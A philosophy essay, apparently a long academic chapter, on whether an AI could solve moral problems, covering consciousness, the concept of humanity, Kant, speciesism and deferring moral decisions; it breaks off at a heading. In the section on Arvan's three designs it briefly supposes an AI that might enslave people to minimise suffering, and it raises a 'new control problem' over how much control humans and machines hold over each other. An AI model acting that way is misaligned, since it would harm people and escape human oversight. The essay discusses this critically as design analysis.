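An AI might have a much better memory than human philosophers. Deciding which of Arrhenius's five conditions on population ethics to give up requires keeping track of what each condition implies in a great many cases, and philosophers work through these a few at a time. An AI might also have more time. Modern population ethics is only a few decades old, so the "long reflection" that has failed to settle it has taken up only part of the working lives of a small number of people. And an AI might have less at stake. Everyone who has argued about what the living owe to future generations was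 alive at the time, so they had something to lose if the living owed a great deal.

The history Evers recounts gives some support to the idea that time helps. After centuries of resistance, scientists of the mind have largely abandoned racial hierarchies, and attempts to prove that women have inferior minds have at least lost some momentum. The people who made these changes were no more conscious than their predecessors, but they had better evidence and had heard more of the objections.

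A sceptic can answer that memory, time and impartiality remedy ignorance, haste and bias, which the first step of the argument already excluded. The remaining question is whether a son should put his father before three strangers, and Adam has not forgotten some detail that would settle it. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that we can tell which disagreements would survive much better thinking. Nobody has thought about a moral question for a thousand years with a perfect memory, so we can't be sure that we can. Some apparent clashes of principle might depend on mistakes that no human has noticed.

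So step 2 is true, but it removes only one reason for optimism, the idea that feeling alone would be enough. To conclude that a machine would fail, the sceptic must also show that none of the machine's other advantages would help, and that depends on steps 3 and 4.

Step 2 can also mislead because it compares a conscious machine with a conscious person. Suppose that moral understanding requires both feeling and the ability to keep track of an enormous number of cases. People can feel, and an unconscious machine might be able to keep track of the cases. Adding consciousness to that machine would then produce a combination that has never existed, even though people are already conscious. Whether consciousness would help therefore depends partly on whether it is necessary.

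All this assumes that the machine's consciousness would resemble ours. Evers thinks it could be so different that we could neither detect nor understand it. If she is right, human history is a poor guide to how such a machine would feel about outsiders, though the machine might still pick up our prejudices from its data. The machine might also be of little use to Adam, who could not know what its feelings were about.

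### The case that a moral agent must feel

Philosophers of mind sometimes imagine zombies, which are physically identical to people and behave exactly like them but have no experience. A zombie would give to charity, insult people and betray its friends just as we do, but it would never feel empathy or guilt. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms can't be either. Algorithms resemble zombies in that they take over some human decisions, such as whom to hire, without feeling anything.

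Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to govern itself and answer to others for its conduct, and that both require it to respond to reasons. She takes a reason to be something that matters to the agent, and holds that nothing matters to a being without feelings. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. A person would have a reason to help because the woman's arms ache. The robot has no wish to relieve the ache and no idea what it feels like, so it is only following an instruction. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

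People, by contrast, have what Véliz calls an internal moral lab. When we think of an act that would injure somebody, we remember what pain is like and flinch. When we think of making a friend happy, we enjoy the prospect. Véliz follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. She also gives the example of psychopaths, who are often intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse. In her view they cannot appreciate morality, which suggests that greater intelligence alone would not make a machine a moral agent.

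Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of suffering. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour. This is sensible, but it means much of our understanding of other people's pain comes from inference and from what they tell us. The disagreement is about whether anyone could begin to understand pain this way without ever having felt any.

Véliz gives two answers to the possible objection that a machine which always behaved like a moral agent would be one. The first is that we may never build such a machine, because programmers have to give it stand-ins for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry would work quite well until the machine had to vaccinate a child. Programmers could add an exception, but sooner or later the machine would meet a case they had not foreseen. Her second answer, which she considers more important, is that if we blame algorithms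 for the harm they do, the people who built and used them will escape responsibility. This second answer is a good reason not to blame algorithms, but it has no bearing on whether their answers to moral questions are correct.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that would choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a code, so nobody can program it. The second is that even a machine that fired only when it should would not be acting for the right reasons. The second objection has some intuitive force. If two soldiers each spare an enemy with his hands up, one because the man has surrendered and the other because a camera is pointing at them, most of us would admire only the first. On this view, a machine that spares the enemy does not deserve admiration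 either.

A more modest claim is that feelings help people notice what matters. Farisco, Evers and Salles (2020), in *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence*, say that empathy often works as a moral compass because it helps carers notice needs they might otherwise miss. They conclude that we should be cautious about replacing people with AI in the care of patients, children and the elderly. But if this is what empathy is for, a machine that noticed the same needs in some other way would not need to feel it.

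Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that even a conscious machine would fall short of moral competence, because ethics depends on having a central nervous system that connects the mind to the physical world. When people are afraid, for example, their hearts speed up and blood moves from their organs to their muscles. He says people know that a murder is wrong because of how they feel when they think about it, and that they could not learn this from any calculation. A machine could adopt loving behaviour as a strategy, but it might drop it as soon as its calculations came out differently. He adds that nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, which has to grow.

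Some of this is plausible. A being that cannot suffer has less to lose from a bad decision, and people might reasonably trust it less. Stewart also believes that our strongest feelings, such as love, reveal fundamental truths that evolution has uncovered. But evolution may also have given us the xenophobia on Evers's list, and people feel that in their bodies too. To decide which feelings to trust, we need some standard besides their strength. Having a central nervous system is not sufficient either, since mice have one and have no ethical theories.

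### The case that feeling is dispensable

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the opposite view in 2004, defending what they called "mind-less morality". According to Véliz, they hold that an agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, whether or not it has a mind, but is *responsible* only if it also has the right intentions. A program that wrongly denies someone a loan could therefore be accountable for the injustice without being responsible for it.

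Véliz objects that independence from human control is not enough to make something an agent, since a tornado has it too. She also thinks it makes no sense to call something a moral agent if nobody could ever praise or blame it. This second point seems right about the ordinary meaning of "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders can use the term more broadly, and it may be convenient to have a term for software that does harm, but doing so changes the standard. It does not show that an unfeeling machine could meet the usual one.

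*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) offers a more interesting challenge because it keeps the usual standard. Semler imagines philosophers and engineers working together to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability they like, but they can't make it conscious. Semler considers four abilities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could have all of them.

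The first is the ability to act on beliefs and desires. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either.

The robot would also need moral concepts, and pain is the obvious difficulty. According to Semler, the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. We can't feel anyone else's pain either, but we can still think about it. Similarly, a blind person can have the concept of red.

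Another ability is responding to moral reasons. Suppose a woman dividing money between two people changes the shares when she learns that one has stolen from the other. She has responded to a moral reason, and we would still say so if we found out that she had felt nothing at the time. The last ability is moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, put it in her own words and apply it to a similar case, all of which are forms of reasoning.

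Semler also has a different explanation of psychopaths. They might understand moral concepts perfectly well but lack the motivation to act on them or choose not to, which would make them bad moral agents, but still moral agents. Semler notes that Purves and colleagues regard the felt quality of experience as a plausible requirement of moral judgement but don't say that consciousness is necessary. If the problem is that nobody can write down the rules of morality, it comes from how people program machines, and a machine that didn't work from written rules could avoid it.

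That last reply has become more important since 2015. Language models do not rely on a hand-written list of moral rules. Semler grants that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately, without claiming that they really possess them. Zhu and Lazar found that leading models covered most of the considerations that experts had listed. This does not show that the models understand what they write, but it is evidence against the prediction that an unfeeling machine would be limited to crude substitutes such as "don't make people cry".

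I expect a critic of Semler's case to ask how the robot knows that causing pain is bad. It could only have learned this from beings who feel pain, and it would also have to take their word for *how* bad. Adam needs to compare ten years of reduced life with three deaths, and a robot that has never felt anything has no experience of its own to start from. But Adam has never lived on a ventilator, so he also relies on testimony to a large extent, though not completely as the robot does. Researchers could investigate whether this makes the robot worse at such comparisons, for instance by checking its estimates against the reports of people who have been through the illness.

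### Whether a good answer needs a feeling author

Most of this dispute is about what it takes to be a moral agent, but solving a moral problem may require less. Suppose Adam finds an unsigned essay in a library book that convinces him his sense of betraying his father rests on a confusion. He can examine each step of the argument without knowing who wrote it. Learning later that the author was a moral zombie may unsettle him, but it would not change the argument.

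Véliz accepts something similar about intelligence. If a program counts how often Shakespeare used a word, she says, we don't mind that it feels no awe at his language. She thinks morality is different because so much is at stake and we need to know whom to hold responsible. But Adam acts on the essay, so he is responsible for what happens to his father, whoever wrote it.

The comparison with counting words does fail in another respect. Anyone can check a count, but a step such as "this sort of disloyalty matters less than a death" is harder to check, and perhaps nobody could assess it without having loved someone or feared losing them. In that case the process needs feeling somewhere, but Adam could supply it by judging the arguments the machine proposes.

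This arrangement could still fail in practice. If people find good moral arguments partly by noticing what upsets them, a machine that cannot be upset might search in the wrong places and produce many clever essays that miss the point. That would make success less likely but not impossible. The arrangement also assumes that Adam would recognise a good answer, which the sceptic doubts for reasons involving the concept of humanity.

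### Three ways to build a moral machine

Even if a machine did not need consciousness, its designers would still have to decide how closely its moral thinking should resemble ours. Arvan (2022) distinguishes three designs in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* and predicts problems with each.

An "inhuman" machine learns or follows moral principles without anything like a human understanding of them. Arvan's example is an AI proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its only aim is to satisfy people's preferences about how their lives go, and it learns those preferences from human behaviour. Throughout history, many people have waged wars and many have tried to stop them, so the machine would find preferences both for and against war. Russell therefore suggests that it should ignore any preference for others to suffer.

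But the machine has to interpret that instruction. If its designers define suffering strictly, by signs of distress such as screaming and weeping, it will side against the Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy and against parents who send a misbehaving child to their room. If they tell it to minimise total suffering instead, it might conclude that people would suffer less if it enslaved them. The designers could make the definition more flexible, or have the machine learn when to be flexible, but Arvan doubts that either would reliably prevent inhumane behaviour.

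He also doubts Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue the values people would share after long rational reflection, because their values might never converge.

Optimists tend to have in mind a "better-human" machine, which would understand morality somewhat as we do but without some of our sources of error. Arvan predicts that removing some errors could magnify others. Suppose an engineer regarded Zack's habit of favouring his own family as a bias, and built a copy of him that kept his utilitarian theory but not the habit. If Zack's theory was correct, the copy would be an improvement. If the theory was wrong, his affection for his family had been protecting other people from it, and the copy would apply it without restraint. To remove errors safely, the engineer would already need to know which of Zack's attitudes were errors.

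That is a real risk, but not proof of failure. People face it too whenever they try to overcome a prejudice, and they sometimes succeed. The danger is greatest in a machine that acts on its own conclusions. If the copy of Zack could only offer arguments, Adam could compare them with his own judgement and reject any that seemed monstrous, although he might then reject a correct argument because it was unfamiliar.

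The third design is a "human-like" machine, which would have a moral psychology broadly like ours. Like Evers, Arvan expects it to repeat human moral failures. He also thinks it would plausibly be conscious and have interests and a will of its own, and that it should then have rights and freedoms similar to ours. People would have to work out how much control they and the machine should have over each other, rather than only how to control it. Arvan calls this the new control problem. He suspects fair terms would be even harder to reach than they are between humans, because the machine's abilities might differ greatly from ours, but he leaves open whether the problem can be solved.

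A machine with human-like consciousness would raise at least one moral problem that an unconscious one would not, which is how people may treat it. Evers is no more hopeful that we would be benevolent towards such a machine than that it would be benevolent towards us. Given how people have treated other animals and one another, she thinks they might not acknowledge, or even detect, its suffering for a long time.

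## Whether moral thinking needs a concept of humanity

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is that anyone who offers or judges a solution to a moral problem must use concepts tied to being human. The philosophers who have done most to support this claim were arguing mainly about animals and people with severe mental disabilities, not machines. They wanted to show that being human matters morally in itself, apart from being intelligent or able to suffer. This is a view about who deserves our concern, and it is less obvious what it implies about who could answer a moral question. Some of these philosophers leave more room for a machine to do so than the sceptic would like.

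### Learning what a human being is

Cora Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, points out that the usual reasons for treating people better than animals do not explain why we do not eat our dead. Someone who has died in a car accident can no longer suffer, and nobody would have to kill him to eat him. His family's distress at the idea can't be the explanation, since they would be distressed only because of what it is to eat a dead person. The usual reasons also don't explain why parents hold a funeral for a baby who lived for two days but not for a puppy.

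Diamond argues that people learn what a human being is by naming one another, burying their dead and sitting at a table where they eat animals. This reverses the normal order of explanation, in which people first discover what human beings are and then conclude that such creatures deserve names and graves. When Mr Gradgrind, who runs a school in Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, calls a pupil "Girl number twenty", he is treating human beings as things to number, which is not like cheating her out of an inheritance to which she has a right.

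Diamond argues that the concept of a human being that people use in moral thought is different from the biologist's. A being that knew all of human anatomy and everything human minds can do would still have to learn the moral concept. Diamond is a vegetarian and does not mean this as a defence of eating meat.

In a later essay, "The Importance of Being Human", Diamond included people who will never speak or reason. She thought such a person still has a human life to lead, and that this life has included a terrible deprivation. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, objects that she never explains what "human" means here if it does not mean biologically human. He asks why his dog, which can't reason either, has not also suffered a terrible human fate. Diamond could answer that the dog has not missed out on anything. But McMahan doubts that someone born with such a disability has suffered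 a misfortune if an animal with the same abilities has not.

### An attitude towards a soul

*Human Beings and Automatons* quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein asks what anyone could learn from the sentence "He isn't an automaton", said of a friend. He answers that we could learn at most that the man always behaves like a human being and not occasionally like a machine. He adds that his attitude towards the friend is an attitude towards a soul, and that he is not *of the opinion* that the friend has one.

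*All Souls* sets out one reading, on which this attitude is the background to any opinions we form about people. Adam could not wonder whether a nurse is annoyed with him if he did not already respond to her as someone who could be. A rival reading is closer to the view of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict what it will do. A chess program easily meets that condition. If Wittgenstein meant no more than this, we already take the attitude he described towards many machines, but it would be a strange account of how Adam sees his father.

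*My Neighbour and My Neighbours* explains that Peter Winch linked Wittgenstein's remark to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a man whom robbers have left half dead. The Samaritan's pity is already a way of recognising the man as a human being. He does not seem to reason that the man is conscious, that conscious beings have interests, and that he should therefore help.

Raimond Gaita describes a case in which this recognition fails. A woman he calls M is mourning her child when she sees a television documentary about the Vietnam War. At first she feels that she and the bereaved Vietnamese mothers share the same sorrow. Then she says that it is different for them, because they can simply have more children. M knows these women are in pain, and it is hard to think of a further fact that would correct her. She can't see that they could love a child as she loved hers, as someone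 no other child could replace. Gaita regards this as a failure to see them as fully human.

### What goes into the concept of murder

Someone might define murder as the deliberate and unjustified ending of a rational being's existence. A person with only this definition could classify many killings correctly, but would miss much of what the word means to us.

Part of what is missing comes from birth. Every murder victim was somebody's child, and anyone who made M's mistake would also misunderstand murder, because they would think the parents could make up for the loss by having another. Another part comes from death, because a murderer takes the victim's only life and cannot give it back. If people could restart from a copy made that morning, as software can, killing someone might be more like destroying a day's work.

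People also depend on one another. They spend years as infants and much of their lives asleep, at the mercy of whoever is nearby, so a killing by a nurse or a son is also a betrayal. That is one reason Adam's decision frightens him in a way it would not frighten a stranger.

People's faces and bodies express what they feel. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, on the philosopher Alice Crary, notes that it would be hard to convince anyone that a man sitting quietly in an office with a book was in excruciating pain. Diamond recalls George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had come to shoot at Fascists, but he could not fire at a soldier who ran along the trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands, because the man was visibly a fellow creature.

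Gaita finds all this in remorse, the murderer's shocked recognition of what he has done. He mocks moral theories by picturing a murderer who stands over a woman's body and cries out that he has broken a rule rational people would have agreed to. The cry sounds absurd because he should be horrified that he has killed *her*. A theory might still be right about why murder is wrong, since explanations often sound odd at emotional moments. But a murderer who understood only the theory would not have understood what he had done.

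None of this limits murder to human victims. McMahan thinks that if a genetically unusual animal turned out to be self-conscious and able to govern its own life, most people would give it a much higher moral standing than other animals, perhaps as high as a person's. Many of us would call it murder to kill such an animal for sport. Perhaps the concept of murder needs a victim who lives only once, depends on others and can show distress, and we learned it from human lives.

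### No point of view from outside

Bernard Williams reached a related conclusion in his late lecture *The Human Prejudice*, without relying on Wittgenstein. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human activities could be judged important or unimportant, although people once believed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Human activities can still be important from our own point of view, and it is hardly surprising that human beings matter more to us. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

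A critic may want a better reason than "they're human", such as "they're self-aware". Williams asks why self-awareness should count. If it counts because we value it, then being human can count for the same reason, since we also value human beings. If it counts because the universe is simply better for containing self-aware beings, then we are appealing to the cosmic point of view again. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* reply that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view, and do not need a cosmic one. This reply seems right, and it weakens Williams's case for favouring our own species, but not his more general point that moral argument has to start from something human beings can care about.

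*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) connects this with Williams's theory of reasons. On that theory, Adam has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already moves him, including his loyalties and projects. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that reflection and imagination might bring such parents to care, and that if they could, the parents do have a reason. If Williams is right, a machine could present Adam with a flawless argument and still give him no reason to act, because nothing that already moves him could lead him to its conclusion.

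Williams also imagined visitors from space who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They offer to remove our prejudices painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thought the resisters would be making an intelligible ethical appeal to loyalty towards their species. But he did not portray the visitors as morally blind. He said that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem. So he allowed for non-human beings who have an outlook we could respect and who can argue with us about ours.

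### Judging a life by its kind

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson need a concept of the human being for a different reason. They begin with how we judge living things. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright, but shallow roots are not a defect in a plant that creeps along the ground. Thompson observed that such judgements rest on statements about a kind of organism, which can be true even when most of its members don't fit them. For example, the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, even though most mayflies die without breeding. He also noted that cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but part of growth in a human being. We need to know what kind of organism we are looking at before we can say what is happening in it, let alone whether it is doing well.

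Foot applied this to conduct in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Something is wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. Similarly, something is wrong with a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him, because human beings get little done unless they can rely on each other's word. One of her examples is an explorer who had promised a servant never to photograph him, and who kept the promise even while the man was asleep and would never have found out.

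One objection to Foot is that some of what comes naturally to people, such as xenophobia, is bad. She can reply that she means what people need to live well, not whatever helped their ancestors have children. But then she needs to know what living well is, and people who disagree about Zack's treatment may disagree about that too.

A machine could learn a lot with this approach. A botanist can recognise a good oak without being an oak, and a machine might learn what human beings need without sharing those needs. But Thompson argues that we know our own life form partly from the inside, by thinking and acting, and not only by observing it. If people cannot put some of that knowledge into words, a machine that only read about us might never acquire it.

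### Three claims inside step 3

Step 3 can mean any of the following:

- **The language claim:** people must be able to state the solution to a human moral problem in human concepts.
- **The understanding claim:** whoever finds the solution must understand those concepts.
- **The life claim:** whoever finds the solution must live a human life.

Williams supports the language claim. He thought that we could not use a standard from outside the human enterprise to decide how to run it, but his discussion of visitors from space shows that he did not restrict moral thought to human beings. A machine could satisfy the language claim without much difficulty. If Adam's unsigned essay uses words he can follow and bears on loyalty and betrayal as he understands them, it satisfies the claim whoever or whatever wrote it.

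On Crary's reading in *Animals*, Diamond goes further and holds that moral concepts pick out patterns which people can recognise only if they have developed the right sensitivities. "Cruel", for instance, can apply to a beating, a joke or a refusal to answer a letter, and no physical measurement would show what these have in common. A list of cruel acts would be no more use to a machine than Véliz's rule against making people cry. The machine might find a good answer by luck, but it would have to recognise the pattern to find good answers reliably. This is a good argument for the understanding claim. Foot and Thompson also support that claim, since nobody can judge whether a human life is going well without some grasp of what human life is like.

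Only the life claim excludes machines in principle, because a machine is not born to human parents and does not grow old, however much it learns. Winch and Gaita come closest to supporting this claim, because they think moral understanding grows out of unreflective responses to other people, such as the Samaritan's pity. Yet M lives a human life, has lost a child, and still does not understand the mothers on her television, so living a human life is not enough. To show that it is necessary, a sceptic would have to show that no other kind of life or training could produce the same sensitivity. That is partly a question about how minds learn, so analysing the word "human" will not settle it.

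The distinction also affects step 4 of the sceptical argument, the claim that a machine that shares our concepts must inherit our disagreements. People who share a concept can still use it to change each other's minds. Diamond quotes a vegetarian poem about teaching children to be gentle with pets while serving them the animals from their storybooks. The poem uses feelings its readers already have to show them an inconsistency, without introducing a new principle. A machine that understood our concepts could do this too, and might find inconsistencies that nobody has noticed.

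### Kant's alternative

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant forbids treating humanity, in ourselves or in others, merely as a means. This rule protects rational nature, not a way of life. Suppose I borrow money and promise to repay it, knowing that I won't. The lender cannot agree to what I am really doing, because he does not know what it is, so I have used him without respecting his power to decide for himself. Any being with that power could make the same complaint. Kant therefore held that the moral law applies to all rational beings, human or not.

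If he was right, a machine with a rational nature could grasp the basic principle of morality as well as we can. It could also usefully ask Adam whether he would be stopping the treatment because it does Zack no good or because other people want Zack's organs.

Kant did not think the principle was enough by itself. He said that applying morals requires knowledge of human beings. A ban on using people, for example, does not define what counts as abandoning a father. Kant also thought that a being with no desires that could conflict with reason would not experience the moral law as an "ought", since it would never be tempted to do anything else. A machine without fear or affection might be in that position, and could know what duty requires without understanding why Adam finds it hard.

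Whether a machine could have a rational nature depends partly on what it takes to govern oneself. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, observes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without direct human intervention, while philosophers reserve the word for beings that prescribe their own rules. She finds no evidence that any AI is autonomous in a sense that would make it responsible, but she thinks the boundary is fluid, because a learning algorithm is already more autonomous than a coffee machine. That kind of independence is far from choosing one's own principles. Still, a machine isn't disqualified just because its designers gave it its first aims, since our parents and teachers gave us many of ours.

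Kant's principle is hard to apply to people who cannot reason, such as Zack in his coma or a two-day-old baby. Some philosophers reply that such people belong to a kind whose normal members are rational. McMahan tests this reply with a case in which the kind is worse than the individual. In his case, human beings are sinful by nature and deserve hell, but God made one woman without sin. A just God would surely judge her as she is, and not by what is typical of human beings. If McMahan is right, rational nature does not explain why we owe Zack what we owe other people, though we may still have some obligation to respect his past choices. Diamond would say that Zack's being human is reason enough.

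### The charge of speciesism

The moral philosopher Peter Singer thinks this answer expresses a prejudice. *Science and Speciesism* quotes his 1975 definition of speciesism as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Singer drew on the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick wrote that no individual's good matters more than any other's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", a point of view that Williams said does not exist.

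Williams saw a difference between speciesism and racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they give further reasons, such as falsehoods about intelligence. People who say "she's a human being" usually have no further reason to give. He admitted that this does not show that they are free of prejudice, because a prejudice might go so deep that nobody can find reasons for it. McMahan objects that belonging to the same species is a biological relation, more like belonging to the same race than like being someone's parent, and that our loyalty to one another greatly harms animals.

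Savulescu tries to show that species membership does not matter to us by arguing that we would probably not be very bothered to discover that half of the people around us were made of silicon and not carbon. Grau agrees that we would not be, but he thinks this is because we would still regard them as human, in the everyday sense that predates genetics. His reply is persuasive, but it does not help a sceptic about machines. If our silicon neighbours are human in the sense that matters, a machine's chemistry does not exclude it from being human in that sense, and perhaps its ancestry doesn't either.

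The charge of speciesism is mainly about whom we should favour, and someone could accept it without giving up step 3. A person who cared equally about all animals might still need to understand grief to see what is wrong with taking a young chimpanzee from its mother. Singer's own theory threatens step 3 more directly. If the right act is whatever best serves everyone's interests, counted equally, then a moral question is about quantities, and a machine might answer it without special understanding of human life.

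Diamond denies that morality can start from a creature's capacity to suffer. She argues that someone who says "this creature can suffer, so I ought not to make it suffer" is relying on ideas about people and animals that give the words their force. Without those ideas, she thinks, we would lose the sense of one being asking another to relent. This is hard to believe about simple pain, which is surely bad for a dog whether or not anyone has a concept of a dog. It is easier to believe about Adam's problem, because Zack feels nothing and Adam is troubled by what he owes Zack.

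Singer and Williams also disagree about the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is aware of everyone's experiences and weighs them impartially. Williams thought that if we could take in all the world's suffering for even a few seconds, we would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that the observer would also take in all the happiness. Grau, defending Williams, doubts that any sane and decent person could find the happiness a sufficient consolation. But this may show only that human minds are too weak to weigh so much experience impartially. A machine that suffering could not torment might weigh it calmly, although Williams could then ask whether the machine had really taken in the suffering.

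### Animals and outsiders

People care about animals, which might suggest that morality does not depend on a concept of humanity. Diamond explains this care as an extension of how we respond to people. We feed birds in winter out of something like charity, and a hunter who gives an animal a sporting chance shows it something like fairness. McMahan asks why our feeling for animals should merely derive from our feeling for people. He cites the philosopher George Pitcher, who wrote that he and his partner loved their two dogs like children. We may respond directly to what we share with dogs, which also suffer and die.

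If McMahan is right about this, "humanity" in step 3 is too narrow. A sceptic could replace it with something like "mortal life" without weakening the argument much. Pitcher's dogs needed food and company and eventually died, while a machine with no body and no needs is further from human life than a dog is.

Another objection is that people can understand a practice without sharing it. McMahan retells Herodotus's story in which King Darius brought together Greeks, who burned their dead, and Callatians, who ate theirs. Each group's practice horrified the other. A reader who would do neither can see that both were showing respect. Diamond similarly says that another soldier might have shot the man holding up his trousers and still fully understood why Orwell couldn't. So a person can understand a moral response without having it, which suggests that a machine might too.

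However, the outsiders in these examples are all human. Hertzberg, in *Peter Winch*, notes that Winch's early work dealt with understanding alien cultures. Winch suggested there that birth, death and sexual relations can help us understand the life of any human society, because every society has to give them some meaning. A reader of Herodotus has never met a Callatian, but she knows that her own father will die. The story therefore counts against a sceptic who says that we must *share* a practice to understand it, but it does not show that a being without birth, death or sexual relations in its life could understand a funeral.

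### When "human" leaves people out

People have often used the idea of humanity to exclude others, as the robots in Asimov's novels do with their accent test. McMahan points out that many societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of foreigners than those of animals. He suspects that the limits we draw may one day look just as arbitrary. He argues that if Diamond is right that we create the difference between people and animals, then the difference is imaginary and we are free to form better concepts.

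Diamond thinks that many of those who exclude others partly know what they are doing. A slaveholder may think a neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves on his deathbed, but he would think him mad for freeing his cows. A slave society denies slaves part of what it knows is due to a human being, such as proper names or a recognised ancestry. This account describes hypocrites well, but it fits less well with people who sincerely believed that foreigners were a lower form of life, and M is sincere too.

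Relying on mental capacities instead would not be safer. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* objects that this gives people with severe cognitive disabilities a weaker claim on our attention. Any concept that includes some beings excludes others, and people can draw the boundary in the wrong place. We have corrected such mistakes before, often by recognizing that the people we had excluded were human too. McMahan is right, though, that our concept has no special authority just because we inherited it.

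Spiegel goes further and wants us to question humanistic intuitions themselves. She suspects that traditional ethics is partly why so many moral problems about AI remain unsolved. She argues that people cannot build their values into machines without a consistent theory of those values. A rescue robot, for example, would have to decide whether to go to the larger group first, to save more lives, or to give everyone an equal chance. Familiar theories imply incompatible answers, and attempts to combine them lead to contradictions.

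She is right that an intuition is not above criticism just because it is humane. But people can criticise an intuition only by appealing to something they find more convincing, usually another human judgement. Spiegel calls for a new normative theory but does not supply one. If somebody did, the people trapped in the building would want to know why they should accept it, and the answer would have to mean something to them. This supports the language claim, but it does not rule out a machine writing the theory.

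### Whether a machine could be a person

Sparrow connects moral concepts such as wisdom and sincerity with the facial and bodily expressions through which people understand one another. He has also asked when someone might reasonably see the choice between saving a machine and saving a person as a real moral dilemma. He thinks we should ask whether anyone could seriously claim in ordinary life, and not just in a seminar, that an intelligent machine would be a person.

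Suppose a nurse let Zack die to save a computer, and then had to explain this to Adam. To take her seriously, Adam would need some idea of what it would be to grieve for the computer, or to feel remorse for having destroyed it. He would also need to tell from her voice and manner that she was not joking or confused. Sparrow concludes that machines would have to become much more like human beings before they could be people. They would need a far richer range of relationships than Turing's test for intelligence requires, since a machine can pass that test by being mistaken for a human in a typed conversation.

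He is asking what it would take for our concept of a person to apply to a machine at all. His view does not make a machine's moral standing depend on whether people happen to recognise it. He accepts that people might respond to machines in ways they shouldn't, and he leaves open whether some machines could have a moral standing that we could never recognise.

This test is demanding, but it does not require human parents or a body of flesh. A machine that people could mourn, and that could feel remorse, might pass much of it. A machine that only answered questions well would fail, and Adam would have no reason to grieve if someone switched it off. But that machine might still understand betrayal well enough to help him with his father, unless the life claim is true.

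## Whether a moral decision can be handed to someone else

Even if a machine that understood betrayal gave Adam a good answer, he might still be wrong to hand it the decision. Sparrow thinks that nobody can hand over a moral decision the way people hand over sums and repairs. He argues this by comparing Adam with two other men who take advice.

### Adam, Brian and Charles

Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage at current interest rates. He struggles with compound interest, so an accountant friend recommends an app, and he plans his loan around its figures. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. A friend who loves cars sends him to a garage she has always found reliable, and he does what the engineer suggests without further thought.

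Sparrow suggests that both men would be foolish to ignore the advice, and that if it turned out to be wrong, they could fairly say they had acted sensibly on what they knew. Adam also follows an app that a friend recommended, but Sparrow calls his behaviour a caricature of moral reasoning. If Adam later comes to believe that his father should have lived, having taken the best advice available will not comfort him, because his remorse will be about what he himself did.

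Sparrow's explanation is that it makes no difference who does a sum. Any consideration that counts for the accountant counts equally for Brian, so she could work out the answer for him. But a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it. This doesn't make it a matter of opinion, because Adam would have nothing to struggle with if every choice were as good as any other, and he can't make his decision correct just by approving of it.

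Sparrow claims that Adam remains responsible whoever advises him and, following Gaita, that how Adam thinks is part of what we judge. If Brian gets a sum wrong because he is tired, the mistake is the wrong figure, and we can describe it without mentioning his tiredness. But if Adam thinks sentimentally about his father, the sentimentality is itself a way of being wrong, whatever it leads to. Similarly, thinking with depth or compassion is a way of getting things right. An app that reproduces a panel's verdict doesn't give Adam that depth or compassion.

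Someone might object that Brian and Charles are responsible for their choices too. Sparrow replies that legal responsibility is irrelevant, since the law sometimes holds people liable for what others do. If Brian's mortgage could ruin his family, he faces a moral decision as well as a calculation, and that decision is his own even though anyone could do the calculation for him.

The three cases differ in several ways, though. Adam's decision is much graver than the others, it concerns someone he loves, and he hardly thinks about it. We can change these one at a time. Suppose Adam had telephoned the panel of ethicists and done what they said. He would have been just as shallow, even though no machine was involved. Or suppose he had spent a week with the app, asked for its reasons, told it how his father had treated his own family, and eventually agreed with it. Then he would no longer look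 foolish. And when the question is small, deferring seems harmless. Someone unsure whether it would be rude to miss a distant cousin's wedding, for example, can ask a sensible aunt and do as she says.

So our reaction to Adam seems to come mostly from his failure to think about something grave. Sparrow agrees that this is a serious fault. But a person who doesn't think can still receive the right answer, and nothing in the story shows that the app was wrong about Zack.

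### Captain Vere's decision

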